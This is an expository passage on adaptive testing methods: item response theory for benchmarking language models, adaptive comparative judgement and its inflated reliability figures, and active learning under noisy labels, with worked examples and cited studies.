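A team that screens annotators or compares two chatbot versions is measuring the ability of whoever answers, so its items work like exam questions. Suppose the chatbot team has a bank of prompts that invite harmful replies. Each version answers some of them, and a person marks each reply as a pass or a fail. A good chatbot passes nearly all the easy prompts and a bad one fails nearly all the hard ones, so the team learns little from paying people to mark those replies. Computerized adaptive testing, which some nursing and medical licensing exams use, uses the answers so far to choose a next question of suitable difficulty.

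### One scale for ability and difficulty

Item response theory, the statistical basis of these tests, places test-takers and questions on the same scale. In its two-parameter model, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Difficulty here is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of success. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. Someone one unit above a question's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% of the time if a = 2. By convention, the average ability is usually 0 and the standard deviation 1. (The earlier formula for an annotator's choice between two responses has the same form.)

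The Fisher information that one answer carries about θ is

a²P(1 − P)

The information from a question peaks at a²/4, where a is the question's discrimination, when its difficulty equals the test-taker's ability and the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 therefore takes about 44 perfectly matched questions if a = 1, 178 if a = 0.5, and 11 if a = 2.

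### The testing loop

Before any adaptive test, the team has to calibrate its bank, which means estimating a and b for each question from the answers of earlier test-takers. The test then runs as follows:

1. Start from an ability estimate of 0, the average.
2. Calculate how informative each unused question would be at the current estimate, and ask the most informative one.
3. Update the estimate and its standard error.
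4. Repeat until the standard error is small enough or the test reaches its maximum length.

Suppose every question has a = 1 and the program starts by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution around 0. The first question has difficulty 0, and a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.40. The program then asks a question of difficulty 0.40, and a wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.07. A correct answer to a question of difficulty 0.07 raises it to 0.35. After these three answers, the standard error has fallen only from 1 to 0.76, so the test needs many more questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this procedure to AI safety benchmarks.

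### What sets the gain

Matching difficulty to ability matters only if mismatched questions are much less informative. The table shows what fraction of the best question's information a question provides when it is too easy or too hard.

| Distance between ability and difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 94% | 79% | 42% |
| 2 units | 79% | 42% | 7% |
| 3 units | 60% | 18% | 1% |

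Suppose abilities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a fixed test consists entirely of questions at the average ability. To get the same average error variance as a perfectly matched test, it needs more questions by the factor

(1 + exp(a²s²/2)) / 2

The factor is 1.07 when a times s is 0.5, 1.3 when it is 1, and 4.2 when it is 2. When it is 2, a fixed test does better with a spread of difficulties, which lowers the factor to about 2.5. Gains are therefore large when abilities vary widely and questions discriminate sharply. A team choosing among annotators of similar skill would gain almost nothing from an adaptive test over a fixed test aimed at their level. Real adaptive tests don't match difficulty to ability perfectly, because they choose their first questions from a rough estimate of ability.

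Noisy grading can shrink the gain from matching questions to ability. If graders differ in strictness, the same reply can pass with one and fail with another, so the chance of a pass rises more gradually with ability, as it would with a lower a. Careless errors make every test need more questions, but they also make matching more valuable, because a surprising answer to a very easy question may be only a grader's mistake. If graders reverse one verdict in ten at random, a perfectly matched question with a = 1 loses 36% of its information, and a question two units away loses 57%.

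### Fixed forms that come close

Adapting a health questionnaire can add little when the fixed alternative is good. The PROMIS project, which develops questionnaires for patients in the United States, has a calibrated bank of 28 questions about depressive symptoms. Researchers replayed the answers of people in the calibration sample to compare adaptive tests with several ways of choosing a short fixed form. Scores on every short test correlated highly with scores on all 28 questions. The adaptive test beat each fixed form on almost every criterion, but only slightly.

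The fixed forms did well partly because the bank was small and measured one thing, and partly because each question offered several graded answers. Such a question works like several yes-or-no questions of different difficulty, so it is informative about people with mild and severe symptoms alike. Hays (2008), in *How does PROMIS compare to other HRQOL measures?*, adds that the designer of a fixed form built from such a bank can match the questions to the severity expected in the population. A two-stage test, which chooses a second set of questions based on the answers to the first, came even closer to the fully adaptive test. A two-stage test also lets a team that uses human graders send out all the questions in a stage at once.

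*Measuring satisfaction with orthotic and prosthetic devices* found a similar result. A fixed form of seven questions correlated 0.98 with the full bank of 15, and an adaptive test of seven correlated 0.99. But *Psychometric properties and reference values of nine PROMIS parent-proxy measures for children* found a larger difference. For parents' reports of depressive symptoms in children aged five to seven, the adaptive test gave 2.8 times as much information per question as the short form. Information per question favours tests that stop early, since an adaptive test asks its most informative questions first.

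### Savings on language models

Studies of adaptive tests for language models often report savings of 90% or more compared with running a whole benchmark, but a short random sample of questions would save about as much. Comparing an adaptive test with a test of randomly chosen questions, scored in the same way, isolates the value of adapting.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They calibrated six benchmarks on the answers of 102 models, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during training. One measure was how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. The table gives the average error of this prediction in rank positions.

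| Questions per benchmark | Random, scored by share correct | Random, scored by estimated ability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Much of the improvement comes from scoring by ability, which a fixed test can also use. Adapting still helps in short tests, where ten adaptive questions did about as well as 100 random ones with the same scoring. It helped even more in reducing random jumps between successive training checkpoints, where ten adaptive questions gave as smooth a curve as 500 random ones. Comparing checkpoints favours adaptive testing because a model's ability changes greatly between the start and end of training. With a stopping rule based on the standard error, one model needed about 20 questions early in training and over 80 midway.

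Random selection is also a weak baseline. Metabench, a fixed selection of questions built with item response theory, uses 143 questions per benchmark on average. Its error in predicted rank was 8.7 places, compared with 8.6 for an adaptive test of the same length. As with the depression questionnaire, a well-chosen fixed form nearly matched the adaptive test, though the fixed form's scores varied about three times as much between checkpoints.

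The savings are smaller for finished models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system calibrated on more than 3,000 models. It uses a three-parameter model, which adds a minimum chance of success to allow for lucky guesses, and stops when the standard error reaches a target. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 questions in the ATLAS bank, it asked 41 questions on average and estimated ability with an average error of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. The advantage mostly disappears when both tests instead estimate the share of the whole benchmark that a model would answer correctly.

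| Benchmark | Questions ATLAS asked | ATLAS's error | Error with 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

Adaptive testing therefore needed 41 to 70 questions instead of 100 for roughly the same accuracy. A team that wants a pass rate rather than a position on an ability scale should expect about the same reduction.

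In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar ratio in simulation. They used a private bank of 2,815 medical exam questions, calibrated on more than 40,000 students. An adaptive test needed 58 questions on average to reach a standard error of 0.316, while a test with randomly chosen questions needed 89. Matching difficulty to ability can explain only part of this reduction, because the questions' difficulties had a standard deviation of just 0.2. The adaptive test also needed fewer questions because it picked the most discriminating ones, which a fixed test could do too.

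When Zheng and colleagues tested 38 language models, the adaptive test used 37 questions on average and took about eight minutes instead of nearly seven hours. Its scores correlated at 0.988 with the full-bank scores. They also report that it reproduced the full-bank ranking perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with its precision. In the full-bank ranking, 12 of the 37 neighbouring pairs are at most 0.01 apart, and a test with a standard error of 0.3 would order two such models correctly only about 51% of the time. The adaptive and full-bank scores also typically differ by 0.15, half what that standard error implies. The results need replication before anyone relies on the ranking.

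A team that only wants a ranking can save more questions by stopping once the order is clear enough. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stops testing two models next to each other in the ranking once it reaches 95% confidence about which is better. Clearly separated models then get few questions and close competitors get many, much as stopping at a lead saves votes on clear items. While a pair is still uncertain, the method usually tests the cheaper model next, since either model's answer helps. If the budget runs out first, it can report a tie.

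The method also handles graded scores, such as a rating from a model judge, by treating them as normally distributed, with the largest variance for middling scores. In tests on five text-generation benchmarks, it used 2% of the full evaluation budget to rank sets of four unseen models. Its agreement with the full ranking was equivalent to misordering about one pair in eight, compared with about one in five for random sampling with the same budget. Stopping once confidence in the ranking was high enough used 32% fewer questions and cost 39% less than adaptive tests of fixed length.

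### Random subsets as a rival

If the target is the average score on a benchmark, a random sample is hard to beat. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 ways of predicting a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark from 50 questions. The methods use fixed subsets, and most use earlier models' answers to learn how to turn a subset score into a prediction. The table gives average errors over 19 benchmarks, first for models similar to the earlier ones and then for stronger ones.

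| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random questions, simple average | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| 50 random questions, regression on earlier models | 2.9 points | 13.6 points |
| 50 questions chosen by clustering, with item response theory | 3.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 50 random questions, predictions corrected by observed errors | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 random questions, simple average | 3.3 points | 3.1 points |

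The regression was among the best methods for similar models and among the worst for stronger ones. Correcting predictions by their observed errors, the idea behind Zrnic and Candès's estimator, was the only approach that beat a simple average in both cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a random sample twice as large beats every method. Their averages support this for stronger models, but for similar models the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, compared with 3.3 points for 100 random questions.

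In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested fixed subsets of questions on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, random subsets had an average error of 3.5 points, slightly lower than the 3.7 points for TinyBenchmarks, a selection method based on item response theory. But an unlucky random subset can produce a large error. Models tend to fail the same questions, so a subset that is too easy raises all their scores together, and testing more models doesn't average the error away. To reduce this risk, they drew many random subsets and kept the one on which a few cheap models scored closest to their average over a larger pool of questions. This lowered the average error to 2.9 points.

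When all the models answer the same subset of questions, an error that raises every model's score equally has little effect on how they compare. In an adaptive test, the models answer different questions, so the comparison depends on the calibrated difficulties being accurate.

### Errors in the calibration

The selection rule favours questions with a high estimated discrimination, a, and some of those estimates are high only by chance. Suppose a bank has 1,000 questions at the test-taker's level, all with a true a of 1, and the estimates of a have a standard error of 0.2, about what calibration on 175 systems would give. The program picks the questions with the highest estimates, which average nearly 1.5. After about 20 questions, it calculates a standard error of 0.3 for the test-taker's ability, but the true standard error is 0.45, and reaching 0.3 would take 44 questions.

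With 3,000 calibration systems, the error in *a* falls to about 0.05 and the test stops after 36 questions, with a true standard error of 0.33. A smaller project can pull extreme estimates towards the average, as Hofmann and colleagues' statistical model does. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative questions, which varies the questions asked but doesn't correct the estimates. A team can also choose questions using half its calibration data and calculate the standard error from the other half.

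Selecting by discrimination does help avoid mislabelled questions when the estimates are good. A question with a wrong answer key usually has low discrimination, a, because better models are no more likely than weaker ones to match the key. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions in random 100-question tests from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and 0.01 in adaptive ones.

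### Several abilities on one scale

A chatbot may be good at refusing requests for weapons and bad at handling conversations about self-harm. A single θ averages these abilities, with weights that depend on which questions the program chooses. Two chatbots may therefore get different mixtures of topics, so that their scores no longer measure the same thing. Li and colleagues recommend explicit limits on the balance of topics.

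The standard error will also be too small. *Enough is enough* points out that information adds up across questions only if ability is the sole reason a model's answers are related, which isn't true of real benchmarks. As a rough guide, the formula for annotators who share errors implies that 40 answers with a correlation of just 0.05 after accounting for ability carry about as much information as 14 independent ones, which makes the true standard error 1.7 times the reported one.

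A scale that fits people's answers may not fit those of language models. In the medical bank, one factor dominated the students' answers, but Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can succeed on complex questions while missing basic, safety-critical knowledge. An adaptive test would rarely detect this, because it stops asking easy questions once a model does well on hard ones. A safety team should therefore add a fixed set of prompts that every version must pass.

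### Questions calibrated on weaker systems

An adaptive test is least reliable for the newest systems, which are often the ones a team most wants to measure. Hofmann and colleagues note that a stronger model will quickly reach the questions that no calibration model could answer, and the test cannot rank those questions by difficulty.

Even questions that some earlier models could answer may behave differently for later ones. When ATLAS calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, its average error in estimating ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models. The error in estimated accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. The medical bank's hardest question has a difficulty of 1.44, which is too low to match the best model's score of 2.25. That model needed 73 questions, about three times as many as models near the students' average.

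Regular recalibration is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of work when people do the grading. To calibrate 500 prompts on 20 older chatbots, the chatbot team would need 10,000 judgments, its entire budget, and each difficulty estimate would still have a standard error of about 0.45 if a = 1. In the automated setting Balkır and colleagues studied, the savings made up for the calibration only after about 70 model evaluations. A team evaluating four versions a month would take nearly a year and a half to reach 70, and by then it would probably need to calibrate again.

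## Adaptive choice of pairs to compare, and inflated reliability

An adaptive test needs a bank of questions of known difficulty, but judges who pick the better of two pieces of work don't need one, because they measure each piece against the other. If the chatbot team wants to rank 150 answers by quality, it can show its judges two answers at a time. A strict judge and a lenient one may pick the same winner even if they would give it very different marks. Schools and exam boards use this method, called comparative judgement, to grade essays and portfolios, and some use adaptive software to choose the pairs. Adaptive pairing makes each comparison more informative, but it has also made results look more reliable than they were.

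### From comparisons to a scale

The Bradley-Terry model gives each piece of work i a quality score θᵢ. Piece i beats piece j with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

This is the formula for a test question with a discrimination of 1, with the opponent's quality in place of the question's difficulty. Reward models learn from preference labels with the same formula. Scores are in logits. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) explain in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* that the standard method of fitting the model finds the scores at which each piece's expected number of wins against its opponents equals its actual number. Beating strong opponents therefore raises a score more than beating weak ones. A piece that has won every comparison gets an infinite score, so programs usually add a small correction.

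As with test questions, the Fisher information is P(1 − P), so comparing pieces of similar quality gives the most information about how much they differ.

| Difference in quality | Chance that the better piece wins | Information, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.67 logits | 66% | 90% |
| 1.5 logits | 82% | 60% |
| 2.5 logits | 92% | 28% |

Adaptive pairing can save more comparisons when quality varies more widely. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 logit, random pairs give 73% of the maximum information on average. This falls to 48% for a standard deviation of 2 and 35% for 3. Perfect matching could therefore save about a quarter of the comparisons in the first case, half in the second and two-thirds in the third.

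### Pairing round by round

Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes the first large trial of the adaptive method, at Goldsmiths, University of London. In 2009, 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of students' design work. Alastair Pollitt, an assessment researcher, helped to develop the pairing program, which worked in rounds:

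1. In the first round, pair the portfolios at random.
2. In the next three rounds, pair portfolios that have the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament.
3. From the fifth round, estimate every portfolio's score and pair portfolios about 0.67 logits apart. The better one should win about two times in three, which judges found acceptable, and the comparison still carries 90% of the maximum information.
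4. Update the scores after each round and repeat until the results meet a stopping condition.

The trial stopped after 17 rounds and 3,416 judgements, which covered less than 6% of the possible pairs. Pollitt summarised the quality of the results with a statistic called scale separation reliability:

(variance of estimated scores − mean squared standard error) / variance of estimated scores

Estimation errors add to the variance of the scores, so the subtraction is meant to leave the variance of true quality. The ratio is then the share of score variation that reflects real differences between portfolios. In the trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 logits and a typical standard error of 0.67, which gives a reliability of 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays.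 Conventional essay marking is often less reliable.

### How adaptive pairing stretches the scale

The formula works only if the estimated scores are spread out by the right amount. Suppose 20 answers are equally good, so every comparison is a coin flip and the true reliability is zero. Ten answers win in the first round and ten lose. For the next ten rounds, the program pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers.

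The only evidence about the gap between the two halves then comes from the first round, in which the upper half won all ten comparisons. If the program adds half a win to each side to keep the estimate finite, the estimated gap is log(10.5/0.5), or 3.0 logits. The later rounds can't correct this estimate, because they never compare the two halves. With random pairing, about 50 of the 100 later comparisons would have been between the halves. Each half would have won about 25 of them, and the estimated gap would have shrunk to about 0.3 logits.

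Meanwhile, the later rounds reduce the standard errors. After those rounds, the estimated scores have a variance of about 2.6, and the mean squared standard error, calculated from each answer's own comparisons, is about 0.4. The reliability is therefore (2.6 − 0.4)/2.6, or about 0.85, even though the answers don't differ at all.

In real programs, an answer that keeps losing in the upper half will eventually meet one that keeps winning in the lower half, so the inflation fades as comparisons accumulate. But most projects stop after 10 to 20 comparisons per answer, and a team that stops once the reliability reaches a target may do so because the reliability is inflated.

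*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate reliability, producing values above 0.8 even when the judgements were random. Hamilton and Tawn point out that the fitting method gives the same scores for the same set of results, however the program chose the pairs. But adaptive pairing makes extreme results more likely. When it pairs two strong essays, one must win, and that essay gets a very high score for beating a strong opponent.

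*Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer, 2022) measured the inflation in simulations based on two real sets of essays. After ten comparisons per essay, the reported reliability was 25% higher than the true reliability for the first set and 52% higher for the second, in which quality varied less. The gap between reported and true reliability fell below 0.05 only after about 20 comparisons per essay under adaptive pairing, compared with five under random pairing. Adaptive pairing raised the true reliability by just 0.02 to 0.03 over random pairing.

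Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations did not represent real data. The objection matters because reliability is inflated less when quality varies widely, so a simulation with too narrow a spread would exaggerate the inflation. But the wide spreads in earlier adaptive studies are poor evidence that real work varies that much, because adaptive pairing itself widens the estimated spread.

### A test with real examiners

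Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore tested this effect on 150 essays from the GCSE English exam, which pupils in England take at 16. One panel of examiners compared the essays in adaptively chosen pairs. The same panel also compared nearly every possible pair among 20 of the essays, an all-play-all design. A separate panel compared all 150 in random pairs. Hamilton and Tawn report the numbers of comparisons and the spread of the scores.

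| Design | Essays | Judges | Comparisons per essay | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 150 | 18 | 14.4 | 4.65 |
| All-play-all | 20 | 17 | 17 | Used to correct the adaptive scale |
| Random | 150 | 16 | 13.3 | 1.77 |

The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97 and the random study 0.70. Vitello and Bramley also give an "all-play-all value" of 0.82. This is the adaptive study's reliability after a correction for how far its scale was stretched, which they estimated from the 20 essays. (In the final version of the study, the corrected figure is 0.84 and the random one 0.72.)

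The corrected reliability of 0.82 still suggests a large benefit, but it is probably a little too high. A random design would need nearly twice as many comparisons to raise its reliability from 0.70 to 0.82. The adaptive study used slightly more comparisons than the random one, so if 0.82 is right, each adaptive comparison was as informative as about 1.8 random ones. But the random study implies that true quality had a standard deviation of about 1.5 logits, and at that spread even perfect matching would make each comparison only as informative as 1.7 random ones.

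Comparison with examiner marks doesn't show a benefit from adaptive pairing either. Vitello and Bramley compared both sets of scores with the principal examiner's marks for the same essays and for other essays by the same pupils. If the reliabilities were really 0.82 for the adaptive scores and 0.70 for the random ones, the adaptive scores should have correlated about 8% more strongly with those marks. Instead, the random scores correlated slightly better. The two studies used different judges, which may explain some of this, so the result doesn't prove that adaptive pairing was worse.

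Another check is to have two teams of judges compare the same work independently. If each team's scores have a reliability of 0.95, the two sets should correlate at about 0.95. Kimbell reports a study of essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school diploma, in which the reliability was 0.95 but the correlation was only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics work, the reliabilities were about 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87. A low correlation can also mean that the two teams valued different things, but either way, 0.95 overstates how closely new judges' scores would match the originals.

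### Less adaptive pairing

Digital Assess, the company that ran the Goldsmiths software, responded by making it less adaptive. Kimbell describes the analysis behind the change, in which Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated 100 pieces of work over 40 rounds. They advised pairing pieces at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart, and ignoring the reliability figure until after at least 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 with a gap of 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and that 15 rounds should then remove the inflation.

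This repair removes most of the benefit. Bramley considers a standard deviation of 1.9 logits realistic, and at that spread random pairs carry about 50% of the maximum information. Pairs at least 1.5 logits apart carry at most 60%. By a rough calculation, 20 rounds of such pairs would give a true reliability of about 0.91, compared with 0.90 for random pairing. With a minimum gap of 2.5 logits, each comparison carries at most 28% of the maximum, less than a random pair does.

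Rangel-Smith and Lynch found that an adaptive program could reach the same true reliability in ten fewer rounds than random pairing, but only when judges could discriminate very well. For expert judges, they give a standard deviation of 6.6 logits, at which the better of two randomly chosen pieces would win about 94% of the time. At the spread in the GCSE study, the better piece would win about 78%.

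Bramley asked Kimbell whether adaptivity is worth it when random pairing gives a secure result with a few more rounds. Hamilton and Tawn report that No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of concern about inflated reliability. RM Compare, which took over the Goldsmiths program, still uses adaptive pairing. Its *What the latest ACJ research means for real‑world assessment* (2026) says that this reduces the number of judgements, but gives no figure.

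Starting to adapt later, or adapting more gradually, also reduces inflation but may not remove it. The scheme in the GCSE study moved gradually from random to closely matched pairs, yet it produced a standard deviation of 4.65. De Vrindt and colleagues' adaptive rule used a different safeguard, drawing opponents at random from a range that was wide while a score was uncertain and narrowed as evidence accumulated. The inflation of 25% and 52% occurred despite this safeguard.

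### Correcting the scores

A team can instead keep the adaptive pairs and correct the scores afterwards. Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the GCSE data with several corrections that pull extreme scores towards the average. A good correction should give a similar spread of scores for the adaptive data alone and for the combined data, which have about 31 comparisons per essay.

| Correction | Adaptive | Random | Combined |
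|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Firth's bias reduction, a standard statistical method | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Based on each essay's win rate | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Based on all pairs, weaker version | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Based on all pairs, stronger version | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The win-rate correction, the most common one in comparative judgement, is nearly useless here because it has no effect on an essay that has won half its comparisons, and adaptive pairing gives most essays about that win rate. The correction based on all pairs adds a small fraction of a win and a loss for every essay against every other, which limits the gap between essays that were never compared. But a version that is strong enough for the adaptive data seems to shrink the estimates from the random data too much, so no single setting suits both designs.

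Hamilton and Tawn's preferred method has no setting to choose. It fits the scores, uses them to simulate the whole exercise many times with the same pairing rule, and measures how far the simulated estimates overshoot the scores that generated them. It then subtracts the average overshoot from the original scores. In simulations with 100 pieces of work and 20 rounds of Swiss pairing, this reduced the bias almost to zero. Hamilton and Tawn could not test the method on the GCSE study's data because it requires the exact pairing rule, which wasn't available. A team that plans to use it therefore needs to keep a complete record of its pairing program.

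Another option is to use standard errors instead of reliability to decide when to finish. Gürel, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement*, stop when the standard errors reach a target between 0.30 and 0.40 logits. Increasing the variance of the scores by stretching the scale doesn't help meet this target. But even with perfectly matched pairs, reaching the loosest target, 0.40, takes at least 25 comparisons per piece.

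Even with random pairing, the reliability figure isn't trustworthy until each item has been compared many times. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends at least 41 comparisons per item, whereas an earlier guideline was 12. The recommendation is cautious because it comes from the paper's most demanding simulated case, which had only 20 items that varied little in quality. Fewer comparisons may produce good scores, but the team can't be sure of that from the reliability figure. Each comparison involves two items, so 41 per item for 150 answers would take 3,075 judgements, or about $15,400 at $5 each.

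### Using the texts to choose the first pairs

Adaptive pairing has a cold-start problem because the program has no scores for matching essays before the first judgements. De Vrindt and colleagues propose initially pairing essays with similar texts, assuming that these are more likely to be similar in quality. A language-processing program turns each essay into a list of numbers and measures how alike the lists are. The selection rule then relies less on text similarity and more on estimated quality as comparisons accumulate.

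For the first set of essays, this rule reached a true reliability of 0.80 with 14 comparisons per essay, compared with 16 for random pairing, which saved 141 judgements across the set. For the second set, it needed three fewer comparisons per essay and saved 225 judgements in total. The inflation also faded faster than under ordinary adaptive pairing. These results depend on how the program represents the texts. A method based on word frequencies did little better than random first pairs on one set, while a method that represents each document as a whole worked best overall.

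These savings come from simulations in which the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. At $5 a judgement, the chatbot team would save about $700 to $1,100 on a set of this size, but it would have to build and test the pairing program.

### When judges weigh different qualities

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all judges compare the same quality. Suppose a third of the judges care most about accuracy, a third about brevity and a third about tone, and they rank three answers as follows:

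- accuracy: A, B, C
- brevity: B, C, A
- tone: C, A, B

If two-thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. The model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. An adaptive program will treat the answers as closely matched and keep comparing them, although more comparisons can only confirm the cycle.

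Differences between judges usually cause less obvious problems. If half the panel values accuracy and half values style, the ranking depends on that mix, just as a majority label does. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* lists such differences among the conditions in which scale separation reliability can be too high. The standard errors shrink with every comparison, as if all the judges shared one set of scores, so they don't include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judges.

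In *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment*, Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot (2025) had three groups of judges compare the same 25 essays by learners of English and explain each decision. The comments suggested that some groups' scales measured writing ability more validly than others. A panel can also agree on the wrong quality. In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) tested adaptive comparative judgement on long law exams. According to RM Compare, whose software they used, reliability was high and most grades were close to those from conventional marking, but the researchers asked whether quick judgements might favour fluent writing over sound legal reasoning. Asking judges about accuracy and style separately, as with the preference labels discussed earlier, gives each quality its own scale.

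If the team still wants one ranking, it can rank answers by the share of comparisons each would win against a randomly chosen opponent and judge. This share, called the Borda score, exists even when preferences form a cycle. The team can estimate it adaptively by choosing how many comparisons each answer gets while picking the opponents at random. Each comparison is then a vote for or against the answer, so stopping early on clear cases saves judgements, as it does for majority labels. Because the opponents are random, an early run of luck doesn't confine an answer to one half of the scale. The score depends on the pool, however, so if the team adds 50 poor answers, every good answer's score will rise.

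## Labelling the items a classifier is unsure about

The chatbot team can rank 150 answers by comparing them in pairs, but it needs a trained classifier to screen all 400,000 answers in its log. The simplest and most common active learning rule is uncertainty sampling, which starts with labels for a few randomly chosen answers and then asks people to label the answers the current classifier is least sure of. In an ideal case, about a dozen labels chosen this way can replace thousands. With human labels the reduction is usually much smaller, and random sampling sometimes does better.

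### A threshold on a line

Suppose a program gives every answer a toxicity score, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every answer above some unknown cut-off is harmful. After labelling n answers chosen at random, the team knows that the cut-off lies between the highest-scoring safe answer and the lowest-scoring harmful one. A guess halfway between them misclassifies about 1/(2n) of all answers on average, so reaching an error rate of 0.01% takes about 5,000 labels.

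An active learner can find the cut-off by binary search. It first queries an answer with a score of 0.5. If people call that answer safe, the cut-off must be higher, so it queries one at 0.75 next. Each label halves the remaining range, and 13 labels guarantee an error rate below 0.01%. For a target error rate ε, random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε labels and binary search on the order of log(1/ε). Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, call this the textbook example of how active learning can save labels.

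Many other kinds of rule don't allow such a saving, even with perfect labels. Suppose the harmful answers fall in a narrow band of scores and everything on either side is safe. Until the team hits the band, each "safe" label rules out very few of its possible positions, so finding a band that holds a share ε of the log takes on the order of 1/ε labels however the team chooses them. Theorists measure this difficulty with the star number, which is the largest number of items for which the family of rules contains one base rule and, for each item, another rule that differs from the base on that item and none of the others. The star number is 2 for cut-offs and infinite for bands. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026), only a fairly limited set of families has a finite star number and therefore gets the exponential saving. Rare kinds of harm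 resemble the narrow band, since a classifier trained without examples of one may label it safe with high confidence.

### Adding noise to the labels

Suppose annotators independently mislabel each item 20% of the time. A single error can now send the binary search into the wrong half, but the team can collect votes at each step until one label leads by four. This takes 6.6 votes on average and gives the right label 99.6% of the time. Thirteen steps take about 86 votes, with a 95% chance that every step is right. The saving is still exponential because the noise is bounded, meaning every item's votes clearly favor one label.

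Noise in human labels is rarely bounded. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives blurry images and ambiguous text as examples of items that are much harder to label than others. Tsybakov noise is a weaker assumption than bounded noise. It allows items whose labels are arbitrarily close to an even split, as long as those items are rare.

Suppose the share of people who say "harmful" rises steadily with the score and passes one half at the cut-off. Misplacing the cut-off by δ affects only answers that divide people almost evenly, so it adds only about δ² to the error rate. But the share of "harmful" votes on these answers differs from one half by only about δ, and detecting that difference takes on the order of 1/δ² votes. If ε now stands for the excess error, the classifier's error rate minus that of the best rule, this is on the order of 1/ε votes. Random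 sampling can achieve the same order by fitting the whole curve, and Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, proves that no active learner improves on that order. Active learning can therefore reduce the number of votes by at most a constant factor in this case.

Without any limit on the noise, even that advantage can disappear. In Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's example, the log contains only one item, and the share of people who call it harmful is either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. Finding out which takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, as with the near ties discussed earlier, and choosing items carefully can't help because there is only one. They credit this observation to Matti Kääriäinen, who also showed in 2006 that learning can take just as many labels when the labels are clean if the true rule isn't in the family.

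Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy avoid both problems by letting the classifier abstain. A coin flip has an expected error of 0.5, so they set the penalty for abstaining slightly lower, such as 0.49. The classifier can then abstain on the evenly split item without requesting any labels. They prove that this option restores the exponential saving wherever the noise-free problem allows one. However, their bound on the number of labels grows as 1/p², where p is the difference between 0.5 and the penalty. This factor is 10,000 for a penalty of 0.49 and 100 for a penalty of 0.40. The guarantee is therefore most useful to a team that can send doubtful answers to a reviewer fairly cheaply.

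### Best-in-class error

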